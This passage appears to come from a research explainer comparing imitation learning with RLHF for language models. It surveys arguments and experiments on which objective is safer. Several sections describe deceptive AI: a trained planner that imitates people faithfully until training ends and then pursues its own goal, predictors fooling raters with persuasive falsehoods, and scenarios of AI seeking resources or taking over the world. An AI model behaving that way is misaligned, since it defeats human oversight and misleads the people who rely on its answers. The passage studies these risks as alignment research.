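The added text changes how much weight the predictor gives each source, but not the sources themselves. In the tenant example, 20% of people give the full correct answer. Suppose housing lawyers write 5% of all answers, and 90% of their answers are full and correct. An ideal imitator that reads "The following reply is from a housing lawyer" then gives the full correct answer 90% of the time instead of 20%, with no further training.

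Conditioning can select good answers only if the training data contains them and the added text reliably indicates them. If half of the replies labelled as a lawyer's come from people who falsely claim to be lawyers, the imitator will answer like those people half of the time. If a developer asks for a better answer than any lawyer could write, the data contains no examples of one, and the predictor might write what a novelist would invent for a brilliant lawyer.

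GPT-3 achieved its best result, 58% truthful answers, when Lin and colleagues added instructions that encouraged it to be truthful. Different instructions changed how often its answers were truthful, but had no significant effect on how often they were both truthful and informative. So the instructions mostly made the model give noncommittal answers more often, without getting it to share more knowledge.

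### The argument that accurate imitation is safe

Christiano's essay on mimicry said that a machine which copies its user never does anything the user wouldn't do. Cohen and Hutter apply this to the worst outcomes in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell from a person. Cohen and Hutter argue that, since an imitator is trained to be hard to tell from a person, anyone who expects a catastrophe has to explain in detail how that training would fail.

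The argument depends on what "accurate" means. Suppose that a predictor copies people exactly in 999 responses out of 1,000 and does something disastrous in the other one. The divergence that imitation training minimises, $\mathrm{KL}(h\|p)$, is then $-\ln 0.999$, or about 0.001, which a developer would probably not notice. The divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|h)$, is infinite, because people never give the disastrous response. A predictor can therefore score almost perfectly in training and still, on rare occasions, do something no person would do. Cohen and Hutter would ask why training should produce such a mixture, and most of their paper examines six answers.

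Their conclusion also has limits. It does not extend to the reinforcement learning that often follows imitation, because they believe that reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term may well be dangerous. It also does not cover imitating text that other models wrote. And a chess model at low temperature is not an exact copy of anyone, since it beats opponents who would beat the players it learned from.

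### Krueger's objection

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger argues that a model that closely imitates a person could still be dangerous. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model trained to reproduce those decisions should learn something like the planning process, but it won't learn it exactly. A person might plan a few weeks ahead or stop once a result is good enough, while the model learns a simpler version without those limits. A planner with no limits has reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference, whatever its goal.

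Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to fit all of its training data. People stop early, take shortcuts and settle for adequate results, so a model that acted like a planner without limits would predict their behaviour badly. A model that acted like a person in most contexts and like a perfect planner in a few would be more complicated than one that acted like a person throughout. They expect a capable learning algorithm to find any small change that would make the model fit better.

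The reply is strong where the data show people stopping short, but weaker for opportunities that those people never had. For example, the data contain no record of people declining to copy themselves onto a thousand computers, because no one has been able to do it. The order in which a network learns may also matter. A predictor that compares complete hypotheses could reject the unlimited planner at once, but a neural network might learn to plan before it learns the limits that people put on their plans, which would create a dangerous stage in the middle of training. Krueger himself is unsure how serious the problem is. He allows that mistakes in imitation may be fairly harmless, and suggests that developers could exclude planners by restricting the kinds of model they train.

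### Does predicting a planner require planning?

Some argue that a rough model of a person's habits can predict most of their behaviour, much as a weather model predicts storms without special knowledge of each cloud. Others argue that this fails for hard intellectual work, because to predict a mathematician's proof, a predictor has to plan its own calculations by deciding which approaches to try and which parts to solve first.

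Yudkowsky has argued from this that a predictor could be dangerous in two ways, and Cohen and Hutter answer both arguments. In 2008 he argued that the part of the predictor that chooses its calculations has the goal of predicting accurately, and might seek control over humanity and its resources because such control would serve almost any goal. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would first need to believe that its choices affect the outside world. Until then, everything it had done would have affected only a calculation inside the computer. It must know a lot about the world to predict people, but a model in which its choices change only the calculation explains all its experience and is simpler than one in which they also affect events on Earth. Calculations can affect the outside world through a computer's hardware, but engineers design computers to avoid this, and the part would have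 no reason to look for such effects.

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that anything able to simulate a human working out how to achieve a goal must itself be able to work that out. Cohen and Hutter agree, but they deny that the predictor would use this ability to act on the world. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and outputs a plan that someone or something must then carry out. For example, the routine might work out which emails would get a computer factory built, but the factory won't be built unless someone sends them. To imitate a person, the predictor gives the routine that person's goals and options, then outputs whatever the person would do.

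This answer works if the predictor gets the person's goals right. A predictor could be better at planning than at inferring goals. It would predict well in familiar situations but might output an excellent plan for the wrong goal in a new one. If its developer has connected its outputs to an email account, any emails in that plan would be sent. Cohen and Hutter's best defence against this case is their earlier premise that an advanced imitator imitates well, but that premise is in doubt in a new situation.

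### A planner that hides, and other objections

Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 how a trained network might contain a planner with its own goal. If the planner predicted that training would change it for behaving unlike a person, it would imitate people faithfully until training ended and then pursue its goal. Good imitation during training would give no warning of this, so accuracy is hard to use as evidence that the predictor is safe.

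Cohen and Hutter give two replies. The first is that the planner has to believe it exists in a world that continues after the current calculation, and nothing in its task requires that belief. The second is that training would gradually remove the planner's other abilities. To score well, the network must contain a component that works out what a person would do, and throughout training the planner only approves that component's output. A part that always approved would work equally well, so nothing in training preserves the planner's other abilities. Cohen and Hutter do not call this a proof, because it depends on the network's design and is complicated if the same parameters are used both for planning and for working out what a person would do. They also point out that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, so applying its argument to imitators is an extension.

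An imitator might also cause harm by continuing a story. In a 2022 scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, a model comes to treat its own recent outputs as the opening of a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continues the story. Cohen and Hutter answer that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so the imitator would write a description of a takeover rather than instructions that work. A prompt can make an imitator play a superintelligent character, but the character's plans will be only as good as the author's. This answer is weaker if the imitator exceeds its authors by pooling what many of them know.

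In 2016 Christiano raised a stranger possibility, which he considered possible rather than likely. A very general predictor covers many possible explanations of its data, including worlds with intelligent inhabitants. Some of those inhabitants might send out sequences that match our data so that the predictor gives them weight, then insert a harmful false prediction at a critical moment. Cohen and Hutter reply that this explanation needs the inhabitants to pick our world out of some range of worlds. They argue that an explanation that picks our world from the same range directly is shorter, so the predictor should favour it.

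These replies are arguments about which explanations are simplest and what training tends to preserve, and Cohen and Hutter do not support them with experiments. The replies make it seem less likely that the imitator would deliberately try to take control. Even if they are all correct, ordinary inaccuracy in unfamiliar situations remains a problem.

### Right on almost every question

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano shows that high average accuracy can guarantee little. He imagines a very good predictor that reads a log of questions and answers and predicts the next entry. To answer a question, the machine adds it to the log and outputs the predicted answer. With a probability of 1%, the machine also draws a random training question. A person spends a few days answering it and can consult the machine's predictions on as many related questions as they like. The question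 and the person's answer then go into the log.

If the predictions are perfect, the machine gives the answers the person would reach after unlimited consultation with themselves. These answers, which Christiano calls the person's *considered judgment*, could be much better than the person's unaided answers. For example, to find out whether White wins from a chess position, the person only has to ask the machine about the position after each possible move, and those questions lead to others until the game ends.

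The scheme fails if the predictor is even slightly imperfect. The training questions are random computer files of up to a gigabyte, and almost all of them are gibberish. If one in 100,000 makes sense, a predictor that is wrong about every sensible question and right about the rest is still 99.999% accurate in training, yet every answer that anyone wants from it is wrong. The person's response to a sensible question is also hard to predict, because someone who drew a random file and found a clear question about scientific method would reasonably suspect that something strange was going on.

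Christiano's fix is to train on the questions that people and the machine actually ask. The predictor learns to predict questions as well as answers, and each training round has four steps:

1. The predictor generates a question of the kind it expects somebody to ask.
2. The person answers it, consulting the machine as before.
3. The machine picks at random one of the questions that it received during the round.
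4. With equal probability, the machine adds to the log either the generated question with the person's answer, or the question it picked, marked as an example of a real question.

If the predictor learns what real questions look like, the training questions follow the same distribution as the real ones. A predictor that gets 0.001% of training questions wrong then also gets 0.001% of real questions wrong.

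That keeps the average answer accurate, but the most important answers can still be wrong. If one real question in 100,000 concerns something irreversible, the predictor can get every such question wrong and still be 99.999% accurate. Language-model developers face a similar difficulty when users start asking for things the training prompts didn't include.

Christiano also worries about bad answers that reproduce themselves. Suppose some text $V$ would lead anyone who consulted it to give $V$ as their own answer. A machine that always answered $V$ would agree perfectly with the person's considered judgment. He thinks this extreme case is unlikely, since a person can answer some questions without consulting anything, but less complete versions could spread through a network of related questions.

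### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

A rare question is less dangerous if the predictor can detect that it might be wrong and refer the question to a person. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that does this. It starts with a weighted list of hypotheses about how the person, called the demonstrator, chooses actions. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the action well. It keeps a top set of plausible hypotheses. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every hypothesis with a higher weight, where $\alpha$ is a small number that the designer chooses.

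The imitator then takes the most pessimistic view of every action. It chooses action $a$ itself with probability

$$m(a)=\min_{\pi\,\in\,\text{top set}}\pi(a),$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that hypothesis $\pi$ gives to the demonstrator choosing $a$. The probability left over,

$$\theta=1-\sum_a m(a),$$

is the chance that it asks the demonstrator to choose instead. Suppose one hypothesis gives "left" 90% and "right" 10%, and another gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator goes left with probability 60%, goes right with probability 10%, and asks 30% of the time. If the hypotheses agreed, it would never ask.

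As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, $m(a)$ cannot exceed $h(a)$, the demonstrator's real probability of choosing $a$. Counting the times when the imitator asks, the total probability of $a$ is

$$m(a)+\theta\,h(a)\le(1+\theta)\,h(a).$$

So no action is more than twice as likely as it would be if the demonstrator were acting, and an action the demonstrator would never take has zero probability. Ordinary imitation training doesn't guarantee this. It leaves the divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator unchecked, and Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on that divergence.

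They also prove that the imitator asks less and less often, and that the true hypothesis stays in the top set throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. Unlike earlier theory, these results don't assume that the world can restart after a mistake, so a driver with only one car gets the same guarantee as one who receives a new car after every crash.

In a simulated test, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients, each of whom would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million hypotheses. It asked for help on roughly 4% of the requests, an average of 487 times per run over 20 runs, and no client left in any of them.

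The theorems guarantee much less than this. If all the hypotheses in the restaurant test started with equal weight, the chance of losing the true one is at most about five in a billion. But the limit on asking, which bounds the expected sum of $\theta^3$ over all steps, is about $2\times10^{50}$, although the test has only 32,768 steps. The general guarantee about unlikely events is similarly weak, since in this test it is informative only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. For more likely events, only the experiment supports the favourable result.

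The guarantees also hold only if the true description of the demonstrator is on the imitator's list, which Cohen and colleagues admit is unrealistic for many uses. They hope that a close approximation would be enough but do not prove it. The designer has to set $\alpha$ well below the initial weight of the true hypothesis without knowing which hypothesis that is. The strongest results further assume that the world and the demonstrator respond in the same way regardless of who chose the earlier actions. Yudkowsky's example of a person consulted after 99 questions they never saw would break this assumption if the person behaves differently as a result. A demonstrator also has to be available whenever the imitator asks, which is easier to arrange for restaurant recommendations than for a car approaching a junction.

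## What have direct comparisons of the two kinds of training found?

Several research groups have trained comparable models both ways and tested which gives better responses. The satisfaction-trained model usually goes through imitation first, so most of these experiments compare imitation alone with imitation followed by training on ratings. How strongly a win favours one method depends on how much data and human work went into each model, and on who judged the responses. If the judges resemble the raters who supplied the training data, a win for the satisfaction-trained model shows that it learned what those raters like. It is only weak evidence that the responses are better, because the judges will probably overlook the same mistakes the raters did.

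### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added short summaries. They trained language models for imitation by fine-tuning them to predict these summaries. They trained for satisfaction by applying RLHF to an imitation-trained model, using about 65,000 comparisons from paid labellers.

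Labellers then compared each model's summaries with the authors' own. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, but those of an imitation model ten times its size only 43% of the time. An RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still. Its summaries were also longer, which explains about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred its summaries to the authors' about 65% of the time.

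Labellers who scored summaries out of 7 gave full marks to 45% of those from the larger RLHF model, 20% of those from the imitation model of the same size, and 23% of the human-written summaries that the imitation model was trained to copy. The imitation model's summaries were already rated almost as highly as the human ones, so imitating them more closely would have improved its ratings little.

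*Learning to summarize from human feedback* also tested the Reddit-trained models on news articles, and an appendix gives the average scores out of 7.

| Source of the summary | 1.3 billion parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Reddit summaries | 4.26 | 4.41 |
| RLHF on Reddit summaries | 4.86 | 5.25 |
| Imitation of news summaries | not tested | 5.40 |

The larger RLHF model scored almost as well as a model that had trained on news, although its summaries were little more than half as long. The news sites' own summaries averaged 5.54, while copying the first three sentences of an article scored 6.23. The researchers suspected an error and examined 143 of these comparisons. In 20 of them, labellers had rated the copied opening at least three points higher. In those 20 comparisons, 13 of the news-site summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information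 that was not in the article. The sites had probably written them as highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, and a model that imitated them perfectly would reproduce both faults.

Log-probability under an imitation model was also a poor guide to which summaries people liked. When labellers chose between two summaries by RLHF models, they preferred the one with the higher log-probability no more than half of the time. They preferred the one that the reward model scored higher 62% of the time.

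Stiennon and colleagues did not put equal human effort into the two methods. The imitation models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own purposes, while trained labellers spent thousands of hours comparing summaries for the other method. For a fair test, the researchers would have had to pay the same labellers to spend as long writing summaries, which they considered too expensive.

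Labellers from the same pool supplied the training data and judged the results. To check the labellers' work, the researchers made some of the same comparisons themselves, and they agreed with the labellers about as often as with each other. This suggests that the labellers were judging what the researchers wanted them to judge, but this check would miss a mistake that both groups made. In the 2019 experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, raters had rewarded a model for copying its source, but this time the larger RLHF model copied slightly less than the imitation model.

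### Equal numbers of human labels

A year later, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) made the comparison that had been too expensive before. Its models summarise a book by summarising short passages, then summarising the summaries until one is left. For the passages, the same trained labellers wrote summaries and compared them. The researchers used models with 6 billion parameters and gave each method the same number of human labels.

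| Total labels | Imitation only | Imitation, then RLHF | Better summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 written summaries | 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons | About equal |
| 20,000 | 20,000 written summaries | 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons | RLHF |

Comparing two summaries took a third of the time needed to write one. If a comparison counts as one unit of labour and a written summary as three, the RLHF model in the second row required 40,000 units and the imitation model 60,000. The RLHF model therefore performed better with a third less human time. The result also shows why developers use demonstrations first. Additional written summaries helped less and less, and comparisons became a better use of time only after the model had reached a reasonable standard.

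The researchers also tested summaries of 40 popular books from 2020. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and each other's. The RLHF models clearly beat the imitation model at 175 billion parameters, but their advantage was smaller at 6 billion. They had also used much more human data than the imitation models, so this comparison wasn't equal. On average, all the models' summaries scored well below those written by people.

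*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* tested whether another model could answer questions about a story from its summary alone, a measure that didn't depend on labellers. It reports these results only for RLHF models, so they don't show whether RLHF summaries preserve more of the story than imitation summaries do.

### Recognising the better response

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, compared the two kinds of training across a wider range of model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They trained models at Anthropic either to imitate good examples or to prefer good examples to bad ones, then measured accuracy on existing datasets. In one test, a model had to pick the better of two summaries. The datasets already contained the answers, so no new raters were needed.

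The advantage of preference training over imitation depended on the kind of judgement. On three datasets where quality varies by degree, such as summaries, preference training did much better, and its lead tended to grow with model size. On six datasets with only two possible labels, such as whether a program passes its tests, the two methods performed about equally, possibly because an example of a working program already conveys most of what a pass or fail label would add, while an example of a good summary doesn't show which of two weaker summaries is worse.

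This experiment tested how well models recognise good responses, not how well they write them. Askell and colleagues expected the two abilities to be closely related, because reinforcement learning can only reward the good responses that the preference model recognises. But a preference model that is accurate on a fixed dataset can still be easy to exploit, as the experiments on over-optimisation showed.

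### Why does reinforcement learning help at all?

Many earlier studies found that training a predictor through a reward model gives better results than training it directly on the stored human comparisons, as DPO does. This is surprising, because the reward model learns from those same comparisons and the predictor's own attempts contain no new human judgement. As Swamy and colleagues point out, processing data can lose information about people's preferences but can't create any.

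The study isolates one difference between imitation and satisfaction, which is whether the predictor trains on stored responses or on responses it generates. It doesn't compare the two kinds of training themselves, because both of its methods learn from preferences.

Swamy and colleagues first prove that the detour should make no difference under ideal conditions. Suppose that reinforcement learning maximises the reward model's score $\hat r$ plus a bonus for varied responses. The best predictor is then

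$$p^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\hat r(x,y')}}.$$

Direct training in its simplest form amounts to using the predictor's own log-probability as the score, $\hat r(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)$. With that score, the numerator of the fraction becomes $p(y\mid x)$ and the denominator becomes 1, so reinforcement learning returns the same predictor. If the reward model and the predictor can express the same set of scores, and training always finds the best one, both methods produce the same predictor.

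They prove a related result for imitation. A developer can treat a person's response as the winner and the predictor's own response as the loser, and train on that comparison. In a simple version of this method, the predictor's own responses have no effect on average, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[\nabla\log p(y\mid x)]=\nabla\sum_y p(y\mid x)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Only the person's response is left, and the training is the same as ordinary imitation. The predictor's attempts are useful only if something distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

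Using a reward model did help in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The *offline* predictor trained on stored human comparisons. The *online* predictor generated 25 summaries of each post, which were scored by a reward model fitted to the same comparisons, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Both used DPO with the same settings, starting model and number of training steps. The online predictor's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap was about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the human data.

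They then tested several explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The online predictor trains for longer | Gave the offline predictor a second pass through its data | Online training still won |
| The penalty for moving away from the starting model works better online | Used the same form of penalty for both | The gap remained |
| Extra samples make the best predictor easier to find | Nearly tripled the data for online training by adding posts | Almost no improvement |
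| Reward models make better use of varied data | Trained everything on samples from a single model | Online training still helped |

Swamy and colleagues think these factors may contribute, but favour the explanation that judging a summary can be easier than producing one. A reward model scores a finished summary, and a simple rule may be enough for that. A predictor chooses one token at a time, so it must account for every way a half-written sentence could end. In their view, the reward model learns the simple rule from limited data, and reinforcement learning then finds tokens that satisfy it.

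If this explanation is right, a reward model can be much smaller than the predictor, and the researchers found that small reward models picked summaries almost as well as large ones. The online advantage should also disappear when judging a response is no easier than producing one. When the researchers limited summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan, the advantage shrank to about one point, and it disappeared in the word-matching test described earlier. The researchers say these results don't refute the explanation, but don't prove it either.

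In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a model online both with and without a reward model, and found no version without one that was competitive. So fresh attempts alone did not explain the benefit in their experiment either.

### When the judge supplied the training data

In the main experiment by Swamy and colleagues, people compared the summaries used for training, and GPT-4o judged the final ones. This is better than using the same judge for both, though GPT-4o may share people's weaknesses, such as a liking for confident prose. The researchers also measured how well each predictor fitted the human comparisons, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The online predictor scored higher on this measure too, so its advantage did not come only from exploiting GPT-4o's judgments. But fit to the raters' choices is not a measure of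 true quality. The evidence from the two-word test is weaker, because GPT-4o both ranked the training summaries and judged the final ones.

Asghari and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been through supervised fine-tuning, and simulated human choices with a reward model based on Google's larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their new form of RLHF needed fewer than 20,000 simulated choices to match ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. They measured success by how often the trained model beat the imitation-only model on 1,000 new prompts, as judged by the same reward model that had supplied the training choices.

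Testing on new prompts shows whether the training carries over to other questions, but not whether the simulator's judgements are right. If the simulator overrates confident errors, a model that makes more of them will win more often. The study is good evidence that online training reaches its target with less data. Its claim that a million choices could be as effective as a billion is an extrapolation.

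In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, which used tasks with known answers, RLHF raised approval but barely improved correctness. The summary studies have no comparable independent measure for both methods. They show that RLHF is better at producing summaries that careful labellers like, even with equal human effort, but it is less certain how much better those summaries are in other respects.

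### Cards and street directions

If a program checks the answer, a persuasive argument can't mislead the grader, although the program may still check the wrong thing. Reinforcement learning with such a check is not satisfaction training, but like satisfaction training it uses the predictor's own attempts. It can therefore show how learning from those attempts compares with copying stored answers when the score is reliable.

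In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained and tested Llama-3.2-Vision, an 11-billion-parameter model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In one, the model must combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. They trained it with jacks, queens and kings all worth 10, then tested it with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13. In the other, the model follows directions through city streets. They trained it to give compass directions such as "north", then tested it on relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated which rule applied.

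They used supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning afterwards, as Ouyang and colleagues had done in 2022 to train models to follow instructions. The table gives accuracy under the new rules before and after further training of each kind.

| Task | Before | After more imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
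| Directions, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, with street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The figures for the cards measure solved problems, and those for the directions measure correct single steps. On every task, reinforcement learning improved performance and imitation worsened it. The results were similar when the appearance changed. Reinforcement learning on black cards also improved performance on red ones, while imitation carried over poorly.

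The experiment did not give both methods the same information. Chu and colleagues compared them by computation, not by number of examples. During reinforcement learning, the model could also revise its answers after reading the checker's comments. Reinforcement learning depended on the earlier imitation, which had taught the model to write its answers in a stable format.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is also suspiciously large. A model that could no longer do the task would still be right some of the time by chance, so an accuracy near zero suggests a consistent error.

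### Better demonstrations

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested imitation-trained models on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The models did well under the original instructions, but most of them scored near zero when the instructions changed.

To find the cause, they built fake versions of the tests. In one, the instructions were to write 1 for up and 2 for down, but the scoring program accepted only the original words. Models that failed the real test mostly passed the fake one. They could still solve the puzzle, but they used the words from their training instead of following the new instructions. The instructions had been the same in every training example, so the models had learned to ignore them.

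The researchers therefore varied the instructions. They replaced the four Sokoban commands with random words in each example, stated what each word meant, and trained by ordinary imitation. The models then did much better with new commands and failed the fake tests, as they should. Varying the values of the face cards had a similar effect.

Models trained on small Sokoban grids with one box did poorly on harder puzzles, with larger grids or two boxes, when their demonstrations showed only the correct moves. They did considerably better when the demonstrations included written reasoning. With both varied instructions and written reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. Lin, Sang and colleagues caution that they tested only decision-making problems, not open-ended writing.

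Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, suspected that imitation had also received too little data. Their reinforcement learning generated eight answers to each mathematics problem, while the usual imitation dataset has one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics and on twelve tests of other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 in the other subjects. Imitation with one answer per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse in the other subjects.

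Hou and colleagues then enlarged the imitation dataset in steps. With about 39,000 correct answers, the number that reinforcement learning had produced, imitation almost matched reinforcement learning on the other subjects. Adding about 98,000 incorrect answers, to match the total number of attempts, made it equal or slightly better. They suggest that the incorrect answers helped because many contain correct intermediate steps. Imitation did best when 90% of the answers came from the reinforcement-learning model and 10% from a larger model, and it then outperformed reinforcement learning on the other subjects.

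In one case, the researchers removed problems from the dataset that the model had never solved during reinforcement learning. The model then did about as well in mathematics and better in other subjects. The researchers suspect that training a model to copy solutions it could not produce itself harms its other abilities, much as the studies of unknown facts found.

Answer format may explain some of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, the reinforcement-learning model scored 45.7 and a model that imitated the larger Qwen3-14B scored 1.1. Guessing would score far higher than 1.1, so the imitating model was probably not giving its answers in the expected format, as had happened with the Sokoban models.

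These criticisms weaken the claim that imitation can only memorise. They don't show that human demonstrations would work equally well, because both studies took their best demonstrations from models. Lin, Sang and colleagues trained a model by reinforcement learning on each task and kept its correct solutions, and Hou and colleagues used a similar source for most of their data. Imitation could therefore pass on what reinforcement learning had found. Hou and colleagues held the number of answers and the training computation equal in their comparison, but didn't count the computation used to train the model that wrote most of the answers.

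*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) filters the data used for imitation to try to narrow the gap with reinforcement learning in models that handle images. Like the two critical studies, it attributes imitation's weaker generalisation at least partly to the data.

### Forgetting

Training a model for a new task can damage abilities it already had. According to Lin, Sang and colleagues, Shenfeld and colleagues found in *RL's Razor* that supervised fine-tuning causes more of this forgetting than reinforcement learning. The more a model's distribution of responses shifts during training, the more the model tends to forget, and reinforcement learning tends to shift the distribution less because it trains on the model's own responses.

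A hypothetical example shows why the source of the responses could matter. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half of the time, in many different wordings. If reinforcement learning removes the wrong answers and leaves the relative frequencies of the correct ones unchanged, the KL divergence of the new model from the old one is $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. Suppose instead that the model learns to imitate a demonstrator who always gives a correct answer in a wording that the old model would use once in a thousand attempts. If it imitates the demonstrator perfectly, its divergence from the old model is $\ln 1{,}000$, or about 6.9. Both new models always answer correctly, but the imitator's divergence is about ten times as large.

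Other findings fit this account. Huan and colleagues trained models on mathematics and found that reinforcement learning tended to improve performance in other subjects, while imitation often harmed performance on tasks that did not involve reasoning. The imitation-trained models had also moved further from the original. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, answers from a model close to the learner preserved general ability better than answers from a stronger but less similar model. Kaplan and colleagues reduced forgetting during imitation by adding a KL penalty, so a developer can limit how far a model moves from the original without switching to reinforcement learning.

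However, reinforcement learning does not always keep a model close to where it started. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model of Stiennon and colleagues ended at a KL divergence of 14 from its imitation-trained starting point, while picking the best of 512 summaries gives a divergence of 5.2. Labellers liked the results of the two methods about equally when the predicted ratings were the same, so some of the extra movement brought no benefit. Gao and colleagues also found this.

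### Variety

Stiennon and colleagues used a KL penalty partly to stop the model from collapsing onto a single top-rated response, but their results indirectly suggest that RLHF still narrowed the range of responses. The imitation models' summaries matched the wording of the human ones slightly better than the RLHF models' did at temperature zero, but less well at higher temperatures. This would be expected if RLHF had already concentrated probability on fewer responses, because random sampling would then reduce the match less.

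The researchers' own judgements are consistent with this. They agreed only about 65% of the time when comparing two high-temperature summaries from the same RLHF model, against about 80% when comparing an imitation model's summary with a human one. The RLHF summaries may have been hard to rank because they were alike, though two different summaries of equal quality would also be hard to rank. Counting how many distinct responses each model gives to the same post would measure variety directly.

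Imitation preserves variety only if the demonstrations contain it. A dataset with one answer to each question may teach a model a single way of answering. Lin, Sang and colleagues note that researchers have blamed supervised fine-tuning, too, for reducing variety. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in their mathematics solutions and found 138 methods, most of them rare. Datasets with more answers per problem covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often in other subjects and solved more questions with them.

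## Does the better objective depend on how strong the predictor is?

Christiano's rule in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* is to train weak predictors on approval and very powerful ones by imitation. But strength may not be a single quantity, because a predictor could become able to imitate people and able to fool them at different times. Christiano thought that practical systems might manipulate users they could not imitate. A developer therefore may not be able to start with ratings and switch to imitation once the predictor passes some level of strength.

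### Four combinations of abilities

The tenant example had a short correct answer (A, with a true quality of 0.6), a full correct answer (B, 0.9), a common mistake (C, 0.3) and a persuasive falsehood (D, 0.1, although raters give it 0.95). Now suppose a predictor too weak to imitate people lacks the legal knowledge to write A or B. It can write C, D and a new answer, E, which refers the tenant to a free advice service. No person in the example gives E, and its rating and true quality are both 0.5.

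| Can the predictor imitate people? | Can it find D when maximising? | True quality after imitation | True quality after satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Yes | No | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| No | Yes | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Without A and B, the best imitator mostly repeats the common mistake. It never gives E, because no person does, just as an imitating robot would not stack blocks slowly if no person did.

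In these figures, satisfaction is the better objective whenever the predictor cannot find D. The predictor's ability to imitate people determines how good an alternative imitation is. Christiano's rule gives the better objective for a predictor that can neither imitate people nor fool them, and for one that can do both. But a predictor that can imitate people and cannot fool them does better with ratings, even though it is strong in one sense. For a predictor that can fool people but cannot imitate them, imitation is better only because the common mistake does less damage than the persuasive one.

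Few predictors could fool the rater in every context. As calculated earlier, a predictor that can imitate people still does better with ratings if answers like D exist in fewer than about 41% of contexts. For a predictor that can't imitate people, the threshold rises to 50%, because satisfaction gives a mean quality of $0.5-0.4q$, where $q$ is the fraction of contexts with such answers. So a developer whose model imitates badly should accept somewhat more deception before giving up on ratings, assuming that D is useless but not harmful.

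Imitation is also less safe when the predictor imitates badly. People give D once in 1,000 answers, but the predictor that cannot write A or B gives it once in 301, because the probability of A and B shifts to the remaining answers. If D had a true quality of −100, this predictor's mean quality would be about −0.03, compared with 0.47 for an exact imitator.

### Which ability comes first?

A predictor may learn to fool people before it can imitate them, because an imitator has to reproduce everything people say in a context, in the right proportions, while a maximiser needs only one response that the rater overrates. For example, inventing an impressive law takes less knowledge than remembering the real one. The imitator also has to predict habits and slips that have nothing to do with the task. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano says the key problem with imitation is that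 learning to imitate somebody is often harder than achieving the same goal by other means. He doesn't expect the problem to become radically harder as AI improves.

To deceive a careful rater, a predictor has to anticipate what the rater will check and what will make them suspicious. This reasoning is probably among the hardest parts of a person to imitate, so a predictor might become able to deceive careful raters and to imitate people well at about the same time.

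A predictor trained by trial and error can find misleading responses even without a model of the rater. If confident answers score well, training makes the predictor more confident, whether or not it represents the rater's weakness. It is therefore likely to learn to fool hurried raters early.

### What language models can do, task by task

A model's parameter count is a poor guide to either ability. Gao and colleagues' larger model exploited its reward model about as much as the smaller one did. In Askell and colleagues' tests, preference training's lead on summaries tended to grow with model size, the opposite of what a simple reading of Christiano's rule suggests.

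Language models learned early to imitate short human-written summaries. By 2020, labellers rated summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' imitation-trained model almost as highly as human ones, and they rated the model's summaries higher still after it was trained on ratings. There is no independent measure of how much of that improvement came from misleading the labellers, so it is unclear whether the model could fool them.

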